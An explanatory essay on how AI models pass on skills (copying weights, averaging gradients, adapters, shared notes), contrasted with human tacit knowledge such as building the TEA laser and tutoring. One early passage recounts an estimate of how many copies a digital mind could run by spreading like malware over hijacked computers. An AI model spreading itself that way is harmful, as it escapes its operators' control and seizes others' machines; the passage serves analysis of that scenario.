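# Copying, merging and pooling what AI systems learn

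## The idea that AI systems can share what they learn directly

A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and every copy starts with all the skills of the original. A human surgeon or translator can pass on their skills only by teaching, which is slow. Writers on AI have therefore long counted copying among the main advantages that machines could have over humans. Some have also imagined that whatever one running copy learns at work could reach all the others within an hour. This is much harder than copying a file. Engineers have tried several different methods, and each has its own limits.

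### How a model learns, and when it stops

The numbers in the file are the weights of a neural network, a system that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A language model, for example, is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Given "The patient should take two", an untrained network spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. The training program compares this prediction with the word that came next, "tablets", and computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight showing how fast the error would grow if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next piece of text. In symbols, the weights w become w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

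Training on a vast amount of text produces a base model, the starting point for any further training. Nobody has written down the rules it works by. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, explained in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* that people program only the learning procedure, and the finished system has extracted its structure from the data. An engineer who copies the model can therefore pass on a skill that no one can describe.

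Suppose a hospital wants the model to draft discharge letters. It can fine-tune the base model, which means continuing the training on a few thousand of its own letters. It can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes drafts, doctors or an automatic check score them, and training adjusts the weights to make drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning can need surprisingly little data. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning* podcast in 2026, Hinton recalled that fewer than a million examples of human feedback made ChatGPT behave a lot better, when one might have expected it to need a hundred million.

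The hospital now starts one running copy of the model, called an instance, for each doctor. One doctor tells her instance to give doses in milligrams, not tablets. It does so in its drafts for the rest of the conversation because her instruction is in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so it is lost when the conversation ends, and the other doctors' instances never receive it.

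Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, ordinarily keep their weights frozen while they process a sequence of text, as the software company Workday notes in its write-up of a talk with Hinton. Nothing passes from one instance to another unless somebody builds a channel for it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed regard the frozen weights as a defect. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need constant updating. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.

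### Copies, skill modules and a billion synchronised programs

The idea predates today's chatbots. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveyed what a mind running on a computer could do that a human could not, whether it was an artificial intelligence or an "upload", a human mind moved into software. Sotala first compared the cost of producing new workers. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and two or three decades usually pass before the child can do productive work. Copying a digital mind would be very quick and cost nothing beyond access to the hardware.

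Hardware therefore limits the number of copies, and Sotala estimated this limit for a digital mind that spreads by hacking. Sotala assumed that the mind could take over no more machines than the best malware of the day (one study had found networks of up to 350,000 hijacked computers), that personal computers were a hundred times as powerful as in 2012, and that each copy needed 10¹³ operations per second. About 12,000 copies could then run at once. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that the argument depends on how much computing each copy needs, because the more it needs, the fewer copies can run.

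Sotala treated the transfer of skills as a special case of copying, in which only part of a mind is copied. Once one mind had mastered a skill, it could pass that skill to all the others as a self-contained module. In the extreme case, a whole population would rely on a small set of shared modules and learn very little individually. Sotala noted that this requires skills to be modularisable, and that nearly every advantage on the paper's list, apart from copying and raw speed, requires minds that are easy to understand and modify. Sotala cited an argument by Richard Loosemore that they may not be. Intelligent behaviour might arise from the interaction of many small elements in a way that no one can trace back to the elements, in which case an engineer would not know which part to copy.

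Neural networks fit this condition poorly. Copying all the weights is easy, but ordinary training adjusts them together, so no part of the hospital's file contains only what the model learned about discharge letters.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) observed in a short essay, *Superintelligence*, that each new copy of an artificial intellect could start life with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated. His 2014 book of the same title lists ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and five in software, in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Under "duplicability", Bostrom contrasts the quick production of exact copies with biological reproduction, where each newborn remembers nothing of what its parents learned. Under "memory sharing", he gives an example that later discussions keep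 returning to, in which a billion copies of one program synchronise their databases at intervals, so that every instance knows whatever any instance learned in the previous hour.

Bostrom adds in brackets that direct transfer of memories needs a standard format for representing them, so two arbitrary machine intelligences could not simply swap high-level knowledge. The first emulations of scanned human brains could not swap it either, since each brain would store its memories in its own way.

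The word "databases" also makes the task look easier than it is for a neural network. Adding a record to a database leaves the old ones untouched, but changing a network's weights alters numbers that its existing skills also depend on. It is easy to imagine Bostrom's billion copies exchanging written records, but much harder to imagine them exchanging the changes that training has made to their weights.

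Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, had noticed that earlier authors assumed uploads could be copied but would then remain separate, with no special way to share anything new they learned. Two copies have the same memories up to the moment of copying and start to diverge immediately afterwards. For minds that store memories across their connections, as brains do, Sotala and Valpola proposed combining the changes in connection strength that each copy's experiences had produced.

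The paper gives a good reason for going to the trouble of merging memories when the minds could just talk. An economist who could benefit from a physicist's knowledge may need parts of it that neither of them knows to be relevant. The physicist could explain those parts, but only after one of them realised that an explanation would be useful. Merged memories would let them find the connection without having to look for it. The proposal was speculation about brain implants, and the paper acknowledges that it skips many details.

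### Hinton's averaging argument

Hinton described much the same operation as something computers already do. The announcement for his May 2023 lecture in Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), says that digital agents running the same model can learn from different data and share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, a transcript from a later podcast, gives the steps. Many copies run on different hardware, and each processes different data and calculates how its weights should change to absorb them. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, and all of them apply the average.

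With N copies that start from the same weights w, and with gᵢ for the gradient that copy i computes from its own data, every copy moves to

w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in both copies, and that training on copy A's data would raise it by 0.04 while training on copy B's data would lower it by 0.02. The average is an increase of 0.01, so both copies end at 0.51. They are still identical, so they can repeat the exchange indefinitely. But neither copy got the change its own data would have produced, and if A's lesson depended on this weight, A has learned less of it than it would have alone.

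If the copies exchange gradients after every step, and each processes the same amount of data, the average of their gradients equals the gradient that one network would have computed from all the data. N copies then learn like one network that processes data N times as fast. According to Hinton, this is how large models can learn from the whole internet without passing it all through one piece of hardware. If the copies train for long stretches between exchanges, the equality no longer holds, and whether averaging still works has to be tested by experiment.

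In his best-known figures, Hinton compares this exchange with speech. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview, he estimated that a sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits and that human conversation conveys ten bits per second at best. Copies of a network with a trillion weights share on the order of a trillion bits each time they synchronise. At ten bits per second, a person would have to talk for about 3,000 years to convey as much. Hinton concluded that digital systems are billions of times better at sharing than people are. The abstract of his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol gives the figure as "millions of times", and this thousandfold difference suggests how rough the claim is. The trillion bits also measure only the size of the message, which may differ from the amount learned from it.

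Hinton expects the advantage of sharing to grow as AI systems move from learning from stored data to acting in the world. A computer can process stored images thousands of times faster than a brain could, so a single network can learn a lot from them. An agent that has to wait for a customer's reply, or for a robot arm to close, cannot speed up its experience in the same way. But many agents can run at the same time and pool what they learn, so a thousand of them gather a thousand hours of experience in one hour. This ability to share persuaded Hinton, early in 2023, that digital intelligence is a better form of intelligence than human intelligence and that he had underrated the danger from it.

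### Mortal computation: the price of being copyable

The averaging works only because the copies are exactly alike, and keeping them alike takes energy. Digital circuits force every signal to a 0 or 1, so two chips whose components differ slightly still produce the same answer. Hinton writes in the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this requires high energy use and precise fabrication. But it also lets the same model run on any suitable machine. As long as someone has stored the weights, the model can be run again even if every computer it ran on is destroyed.

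Hinton calls the alternative mortal computation. An analog chip can multiply by applying a voltage to a component and reading the current, which takes very little power. No two such chips are quite the same, and a learning procedure could exploit the quirks of the one it runs on. The weights it learned would then be useless in any other chip, and the knowledge would be lost when the chip failed. The only way to save it would be to have a newer chip imitate the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process" and likens to education. Another obstacle is that no learning procedure yet found for analog hardware scales nearly as well as backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients.

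It is hard to tell from Hinton's own summaries how much energy is involved. Art Dog Istanbul's *We Do Need to Talk!*, a report of one of his talks, gives a figure of about a megawatt for a typical AI with many copies on different computers. That figure is second-hand, and because it covers many copies, it is a poor comparison with the roughly twenty watts one human brain uses.

Ororbia and Friston's *Mortal Computation* (2023) accepts the distinction but draws the opposite conclusion. It defines mortal computation in the same way, as calculation that cannot be separated from the physical material that carries it out, but argues that artificial general intelligence may need it. It also stresses the advantages of mortal computation in the face of problems like climate change. The disagreement is largely about how often people reuse what a system has learned. Each new analog chip has to be trained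 separately, while a digital chip uses more energy per calculation but can run a copy of a model that was trained only once.

### Four routes from one instance to another

The doctor's instruction about milligrams can reach the other offices in four ways, which differ in what is sent and in what has to match at the receiving office.

The simplest way to share what a model has learned is to copy the finished model. The hospital fine-tunes a model once, on letters that already follow the rule, and starts one instance for each doctor. Every instance has the skill from the start, but what it comes across afterwards isn't passed on to the others.

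The hospital can also pool the instances' raw experience and do the learning in one place. All the instances send their drafts and the doctors' corrections to a single training run, and the hospital then sends the new weights to every office. Robotics engineers call this fleet learning when the instances are robots.

AI systems can sometimes pool what they learn without sharing their training data. For example, several hospitals might want a common model, but the law may prevent them from sharing patients' letters. Each hospital can then train its own copy and send out only the weights, or the changes to them, to be combined. Hinton's averaging also combines weights, as does merging models that different teams have trained for different tasks. These methods require networks of the same shape and, in practice, nearly always a shared base model.

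AI systems can also share what they learn without changing their weights. For example, one instance writes "doses in milligrams, never in tablets" into a shared file, and the software places that file in the context window of every instance when it starts. This method is the closest to Bostrom's synchronised databases. A doctor can read, correct or delete the note, and a model from a different company can use it too. As with the economist and the physicist, though, the instances can share only what somebody thought to write down.

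## How human expertise is passed on: the TEA laser

People who learn from written notes also get only what somebody thought to write down, and the TEA laser, invented in Canada, shows how much that can leave out. In 1970 Harry Collins, a master's student in sociology, was looking for a thesis topic in the University of Essex's laboratories, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). He came across a group trying to replicate the new laser, and later interviewed the physicists who were building it in Britain and North America. Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none of them had managed to build the laser from written sources alone.

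### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser is a carbon dioxide laser that gets its power from running at high gas pressure. It needs an even electric discharge to feed energy into the gas, but above a small fraction of atmospheric pressure the current usually collapses into an arc, like a tiny lightning bolt. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending the current across the laser's axis, which kept the voltage manageable. Its first version ran in 1968 but stayed secret until early 1970.

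By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked each one for the names of others, and three further searches, including a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, found no more. Later he interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain. The laser suited this kind of study because it was easy to tell whether one worked. Building one was also a small project. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could put together another in a few days.

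Beginners found it much harder. Several tried to work from journal articles, preprints and internal reports, and failed. Laboratories learned to build working lasers through direct contact with a laboratory that already had one, mostly by visits and telephone calls. In four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced, someone went to work at the source laboratory for a while, much as an apprentice would. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

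Even direct contact often had to be repeated. Groups visited a working laser, went home, built their own, found that it didn't work and came back with more questions. One British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a laser that ran elsewhere. When the copy failed, they could not tell why, and they gave up.

It is less clear how far this generalises. Collins had chosen a new experimental field, which he thought was probably unusually suitable for illustrating his argument. He also did not rule out that someone could build the laser from papers. A British defence laboratory, which he called Grimbledon, and a French laboratory were both within six months of Origin in building a more advanced version, so reinvention was at least possible. The early articles were also poor instructions, since their authors mainly wanted to establish that they had been first. A later article included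 scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and might have been enough, but when an American laboratory set out to follow it, its physicists first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances.

### What the written instructions left out

Laboratories competed with one another, and physicists withheld some of the information on purpose. Some admitted that they would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. A member of Origin told Collins that an article contains enough to show that its authors did the work, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

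Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. A physicist at Origin realised that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that everyone had thought insignificant. He said he could see this only because of his previous experience. Theory was little help, and one developer had four contradictory explanations of how the laser worked.

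Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One source laboratory supplied equations for the curve of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Physicists at one laboratory found this impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both methods worked well.

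Collins called what the papers left out "tacit knowledge". In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he credits the idea to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into words or symbols. This definition covers both knowledge that nobody has yet put into words and knowledge that perhaps nobody can. Nobody had written down that the transformer's inductance was important, but once somebody noticed it, one sentence was enough to pass it on. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not say how they do it, and a child would learn little from a list of instructions.

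Collins thought that all knowledge, however abstract, rests partly on rules that may be impossible to write down. A teacher can explain in a week how to solve an equation, with rules such as "change side, change sign". But pupils can follow these rules only if they already know how to use a symbol, including that x is the same x in chalk and in print, and that it may stand for something else in the next problem. Anyone who tried to list all these conventions would end up listing every past use of x, and the list still wouldn't determine how to use x the next time.

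It can be hard to tell which kind of tacit knowledge is causing the trouble. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating piece of the crystal loses energy. Western laboratories did not manage to repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributed at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

In a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, MacKenzie and Spinardi add that impersonal means, such as written documents and computer files, are not enough on their own to store or transfer tacit knowledge effectively. Trained neural networks are an exception, because copying the file of weights copies the skill.

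### Skills that die with their owners

A skill that exists only in people can disappear. Fifty years after Hiroshima, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that this could happen to the design of nuclear weapons. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had expected producing plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. Designing the weapon itself looked so simple to Eugene Wigner that he told Edward Teller not to bother joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos. In the end the laboratory employed thousands of people, and many of them worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

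In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the atomic bomb with measurements and a detailed description. Soviet designers set out to copy it. The project had some of Europe's best physicists and Stalin's full support, but it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to build the original.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because producing plutonium in a country devastated by war was itself a massive effort. Britain is in one way a better test, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Yet the British copy also took longer than the original, and its design ended up significantly different. Perhaps a few returning scientists could not reproduce the skills of several thousand people.

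In the mid-1990s, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapons designers, and their number was falling fast. The laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers insisted that these did not replace human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi forecast that if the last designers died without training successors, textbook physics would survive, but anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to go through something like the original invention again. The skill had not yet been lost, and they based the forecast on how hard it had been to copy the bomb. They also accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

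### How much a teacher can get across

Even when an expert and a learner are in the same room, they have to communicate largely by talking. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues measured how much information speech carries in 17 languages, based on how hard each syllable is to predict. If a listener faces the equivalent of 32 equally likely syllables, hearing one conveys five bits, because 2⁵ = 32.

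The languages ranged from about five to eight bits per syllable, but speakers of the denser languages talk more slowly. Natural History gives Vietnamese as an example, with eight bits per syllable and 5.25 syllables per second, or 42 bits per second. Spanish has five bits per syllable and 7.7 syllables per second, or 38.5 bits per second. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a release from the French national research organisation CNRS, puts the typical rate at about 39 bits per second. That is nearly four times Hinton's figure for conversation and would cut his 3,000 years of talking to about 800, which is still long enough for his comparison to hold.

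But bits are a poor measure of what a learner gains. "Use banister rail" takes about a second to say, so it carries roughly 40 bits. Collins estimated that laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other about the electrodes. A few words can save that much when the listener already understands the problem and knows what a banister looks like.

Studies of tutoring measure learning more directly. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring could raise pupils' achievement by two standard deviations over ordinary class teaching, enough to move an average pupil to the 98th percentile. In Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Paul von Hippel traced the claim to experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students. They randomly assigned children to different kinds of teaching, taught them probability or map-making for three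 weeks, then tested them on that material.

The tutored children scored two standard deviations higher, but they had also taken extra quizzes and received feedback on their mistakes. A group that got the quizzes and feedback without tutors gained 1.1 standard deviations, which leaves about 0.9 for the tutoring, including any benefit from the tutors' special training. The gains were also measured on a narrow test of a topic the children had never studied, where large gains are easier to produce.

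Broader reviews find much smaller effects. Von Hippel cites averages of 0.33 standard deviations in a 1982 review and 0.37 in one from 2020. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomised trials and found an average of 0.42. Among American programmes that used standardised tests, however, the effect was 0.21 for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 for those with 1,000 or more. A study of over 17,000 pupils in eight large US school districts found only 0.06 to 0.09, or one to two months of learning, according to THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025).

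Large programmes tend to give each pupil fewer sessions and each tutor more pupils. This accounts for roughly a third of the difference between small and large programmes, according to *Five Years of Tutoring Research*, a review from the National Student Support Accelerator at Stanford University. Maintaining quality is expensive. In one Chicago programme, tutors trained for 100 hours and then taught two pupils at a time for 45 minutes a day. The programme raised maths scores by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations and cost $3,500 to $4,300 per pupil per year.

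All these figures are gains over the schooling pupils would have had anyway, so they don't measure everything a person learns from a teacher, but they suggest that human teaching gets worse as the number of learners grows. A school can copy a software tutor for every pupil, but the pupils still have to do the learning. Early studies of AI tutors that worked alongside human support found modest effects, and the National Student Support Accelerator suspects that pupils' limited engagement limits these effects.

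### The years before a first contribution

Learning a whole profession takes far longer than a course of tutoring. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, a study of invention, the economist Benjamin Jones (2005) observed that one generation can easily leave its machines to the next but not its education, because each person "absorbs information at a limited rate". If knowledge accumulates, every new generation has more to learn before it can add to it.

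In Jones's model, a would-be inventor chooses the breadth, b, of the area to master, and existing knowledge has depth D. The education costs (bD)^ε, where ε is positive. As D grows, the inventor can either get more education or choose a smaller b. Inventors with a smaller b are more specialised and more often need partners to carry out their ideas.

American patents fit this picture. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.70 in 1975 to 2.25 at the end of the century, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields. Using birth dates from public records, Jones also found that inventors got their first patent at about 29 in almost every field. That average partly reflects his method, since he counted only people who first appeared in the data between the ages of 25 and 35. The increase in that age over time, about 0.66 years per decade, is more informative.

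The change was larger among the most successful innovators. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, studied Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, and estimated that the Americans among them became active in research at about age 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. After the two world wars interrupted their training, people had to make up the lost time. This supports Jones's view that the training is necessary, and that the later start is not just a change in academic custom.

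However, *Creative Careers*, a study of Nobel laureates in economics, found that many of the important economists in its sample were most creative well before 30. Jones himself told Scientific American that future scientific revolutions might make contributors younger again.

### What teaching does better than copying

Teaching is slow, which usefully forces teachers to choose what to pass on. The inventors of the TEA laser developed it by trial and error, after others had assured them that the principle could not work. People who later learned to build the laser could skip most of those experiments. Over longer periods, new ideas can also replace or simplify old ones. Jones allows for this by modelling the burden of knowledge as D = X^δ, where X is the productivity of the economy and δ can be positive or negative. If δ is negative, progress makes the burden lighter.

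Pupils also improve on what their teachers give them. One builder departed from the original laser design and found that banister rail would do in place of the precisely machined electrodes. Grimbledon, which had passed the technique on to other British laboratories, later perfected its own distinctive design, and information began to flow back across the Atlantic. Teachers can benefit too. The National Student Support Accelerator reports small to moderate academic gains for both older pupils and the younger ones they tutor.

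A profession can do things that none of its members could do alone. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the microprocessor but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin. Books let people learn from experts they will never meet, and Nintil's *Scaling tacit knowledge* points out that reading is also faster than listening and lets people skip ahead.

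In a later book, Collins argued that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to society. In Taber's (2013) summary, the brains of people in a society are connected in a way comparable to the neurons in one brain. If that is right, it is fairer to compare thousands of AI instances with a whole profession, including its schools and libraries, than with a single human pupil.

### Four points of comparison

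The first thing to know about any method of passing on skills is how much time it takes per learner, including the teacher's time. One of the TEA laser's inventors calculated that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and demands for talks and conference appearances halted his development programme for the whole year.

Fidelity, or how closely the learner's ability matches the teacher's, also matters. The best test is how well the learner's laser performs, because the laboratories' lasers differed in their electrodes and other details, and one that looked like an exact copy could still fail.

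Knowledge can be lost on the way without anyone noticing at first. A physicist who came home without knowing about the transformer had no reason to think anything was missing until the new laser didn't work.

Three of the seven British laboratories wanted the TEA laser mainly as a source of radiation for other experiments. Their physicists could learn to build it without forgetting the physics they needed for those experiments. A neural network, by contrast, can lose old skills when it learns new ones.

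## Copying a finished model: what another expert costs

In 1971 a laboratory that wanted a TEA laser had to visit or phone a laboratory that already had one working, whereas a hospital that wants its own language model can download one. Several companies publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can copy. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the largest such release when its weights came out on 26 July 2026.

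### Thirteen minutes for a trillion weights

A trillion weights at one byte each fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary in a data centre, moves them in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that holds a fine-tune separately from the base model, might take up 100 megabytes and cross the same link in 0.08 seconds.

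K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. NVIDIA lists them in a format called MXFP4, which uses four bits, or half a byte, per weight. At that size the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, but some extra numbers and a few parts stored at higher precision bring the file to about 1.56 terabytes. Copying the file takes 21 minutes in the data centre and about a day and a half over a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

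The copy is exact, and an engineer can confirm this by comparing checksums, short numbers computed from the whole file that would almost certainly differ if even one bit had changed. The physicist who came home without knowing about the transformer had no such test. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by the economists Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), uses the term "machine-tacit knowledge" for skill that moves with the weights without anyone putting it into words.

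### Paying for the training once

Training the original model takes far more computing than copying it. Engineers usually estimate the computing for training at six operations per active weight for every token of training text. Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given piece of text, and tokens are the words and word fragments it reads and writes. NVIDIA lists the size of K3's training data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't make this estimate for K3.

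DeepSeek-V3, an older and smaller open-weight model, gives some idea of the cost. Its full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, according to a passage quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

If training costs F, a developer uses the model for N tasks, and each task costs c to run, the average cost per task is

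F/N + c.

With F at $5.6 million, training adds $5,600 to the cost of each task if the model does a thousand of them, and $5.60 if it does a million. The running cost c stays the same however large N gets. Chatterji and colleagues describe very capable AI as an input with a high fixed cost and a marginal cost that is very low or zero. Copying the model's file does cost almost nothing, but running the copy still costs c per task.

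Developers can also improve a model without making it more expensive to run. Moonshot trained K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of weights and scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams. Anyone who starts K3.1 Pro benefits from that training, but an instance still running K3 doesn't until somebody replaces its file.

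### Paying for every instance that runs

A server running K3 has to keep all the model's weights in the fast memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Eight Nvidia B300 chips together have about 2.3 terabytes of this memory, enough to hold the weights with some left over. Featherless' *How to run Kimi K3 locally* estimates that the hardware costs $740,000, though Featherless sells access to hosted models and has a reason to make ownership look expensive. According to Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*, Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more accelerators, a set-up better suited to heavy traffic.

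Many instances can share one set of weights, so the hospital doesn't need to buy a server for each doctor. At each step the chips read the weights and use them to compute the next token in a batch of conversations. Each extra conversation takes up memory for its own context, and each extra token takes more arithmetic. K3 sends each token through only 16 of its 896 "experts" (blocks of weights), so about 104 billion weights are active per token. At two operations per active weight, that is roughly 208 billion operations per token. Once the chips run out of memory or computing capacity, the next doctor has to wait or the hospital has to buy more chips.

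Rental prices indicate what each instance costs to run. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives K3's prices as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and its speed as about 33 tokens per second. An instance writing nonstop would produce about 118,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $1.78. Reading can easily cost more than writing, since an agent may read a million tokens of patient records to produce a one-page letter.

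Electricity costs less than the hardware. Suppose an eight-chip server costs $740,000, lasts four years and draws 14 kilowatts, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The hardware then costs about $507 a day and the electricity about $34.

### How many copies the world's chips can run

*Counting AGIs* estimates how many copies could run by dividing the available computing power by the amount each copy needs, much as Sotala did. Both numbers are uncertain, and the amount each copy needs is also hard to define.

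In October 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI's hardware produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words per minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of about 80 million people. But GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, the same output equals the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only work that the model could already do.

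Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, later estimated how many accelerators the whole industry could build from the memory chips expected to ship between 2025 and 2027. Running the most capable models day and night, those accelerators could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That is roughly 33 to 170 million agents, since an agent can work all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

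The limit is rising quickly. Epoch AI's Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as the chips' raw computing power, which grew 2.6×. But Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. So a company that wants another thousand copies may have to outbid someone else for the chips.

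### One base model with thousands of adapters

If every department in the hospital wanted its own fine-tuned model, separate copies would quickly fill the memory. Adapters avoid this. The most common type, LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), leaves the base model's weights alone and adds a small correction. Where the base model multiplies an input x by a large table of weights W, the adapted model computes

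Wx + BAx,

in which B and A are two thin tables that hold the fine-tune. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 256,000 between them, or 0.4% as many.

A server can therefore compute Wx for cardiology's and surgery's letters together, then add each department's own BAx. A thousand adapters of 100 megabytes take up 100 gigabytes, while a thousand full copies of K3 would need 1,560 terabytes. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) built *S-LoRA*, which keeps adapters in ordinary memory and moves them to the accelerator when a request needs them. It served 2,000 adapters from a single accelerator with little loss of speed, and handled up to four times as many requests per second as an existing system with only basic support for adapters.

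These tests used much smaller models than K3. Adapters reduce the memory needed but not the arithmetic, so a thousand departments writing at once would still need the computing power for a thousand instances.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

A company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of one model on the same problem, as OpenAI did in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. The agents were instances of one unreleased model and could run code, search a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. They finished about 88 hours after the first of them started.

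Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would work a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved some agents over from other problems partway through. Together they wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI executives as saying the cost was in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. The Navier–Stokes share of that is $6.5 million, or a little over $7 per agent-hour.

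None of the 10,000 agents had to study mathematics first. When a further trained version of the model became available during the run, OpenAI switched the agents to it, an upgrade that a research institute can't give its human staff. But copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas, so OpenAI had to create variety on purpose. It asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and it encouraged them to explore different approaches. Later it used its coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's most useful insights and share them as text in the other groups' prompts.

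It is hard to tell how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI does not report a comparison run with fewer agents. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, and OpenAI gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents as a starting point.

The agents may also have benefited from other people's work. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had spent months on his own proof, questions how OpenAI reached its result so fast. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw his work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from his and a colleague's use of its products helped improve its models.

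### What the file leaves behind

If a second hospital copies the first one's fine-tuned model, the copy will also give doses in milligrams, because training put that habit into the weights. It won't include the first hospital's conversations or saved notes, which someone would have to copy separately.

The copy also comes with no access rights. The first hospital's instances could read patient records because its IT department had given them a login, and the second hospital has to decide for itself what to allow. Patients would want each hospital to control access, although the copied weights can still contain fragments of the letters used in training.

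The new instances also have very little information about the second hospital. For example, they haven't been told that its pharmacy closes at six, or that one of its surgeons wants a phone call before any patient goes home. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that this kind of knowledge could become particularly valuable as general skill gets cheap, because people who have it can supply the context that AI systems lack.

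### Whether the copies are experts

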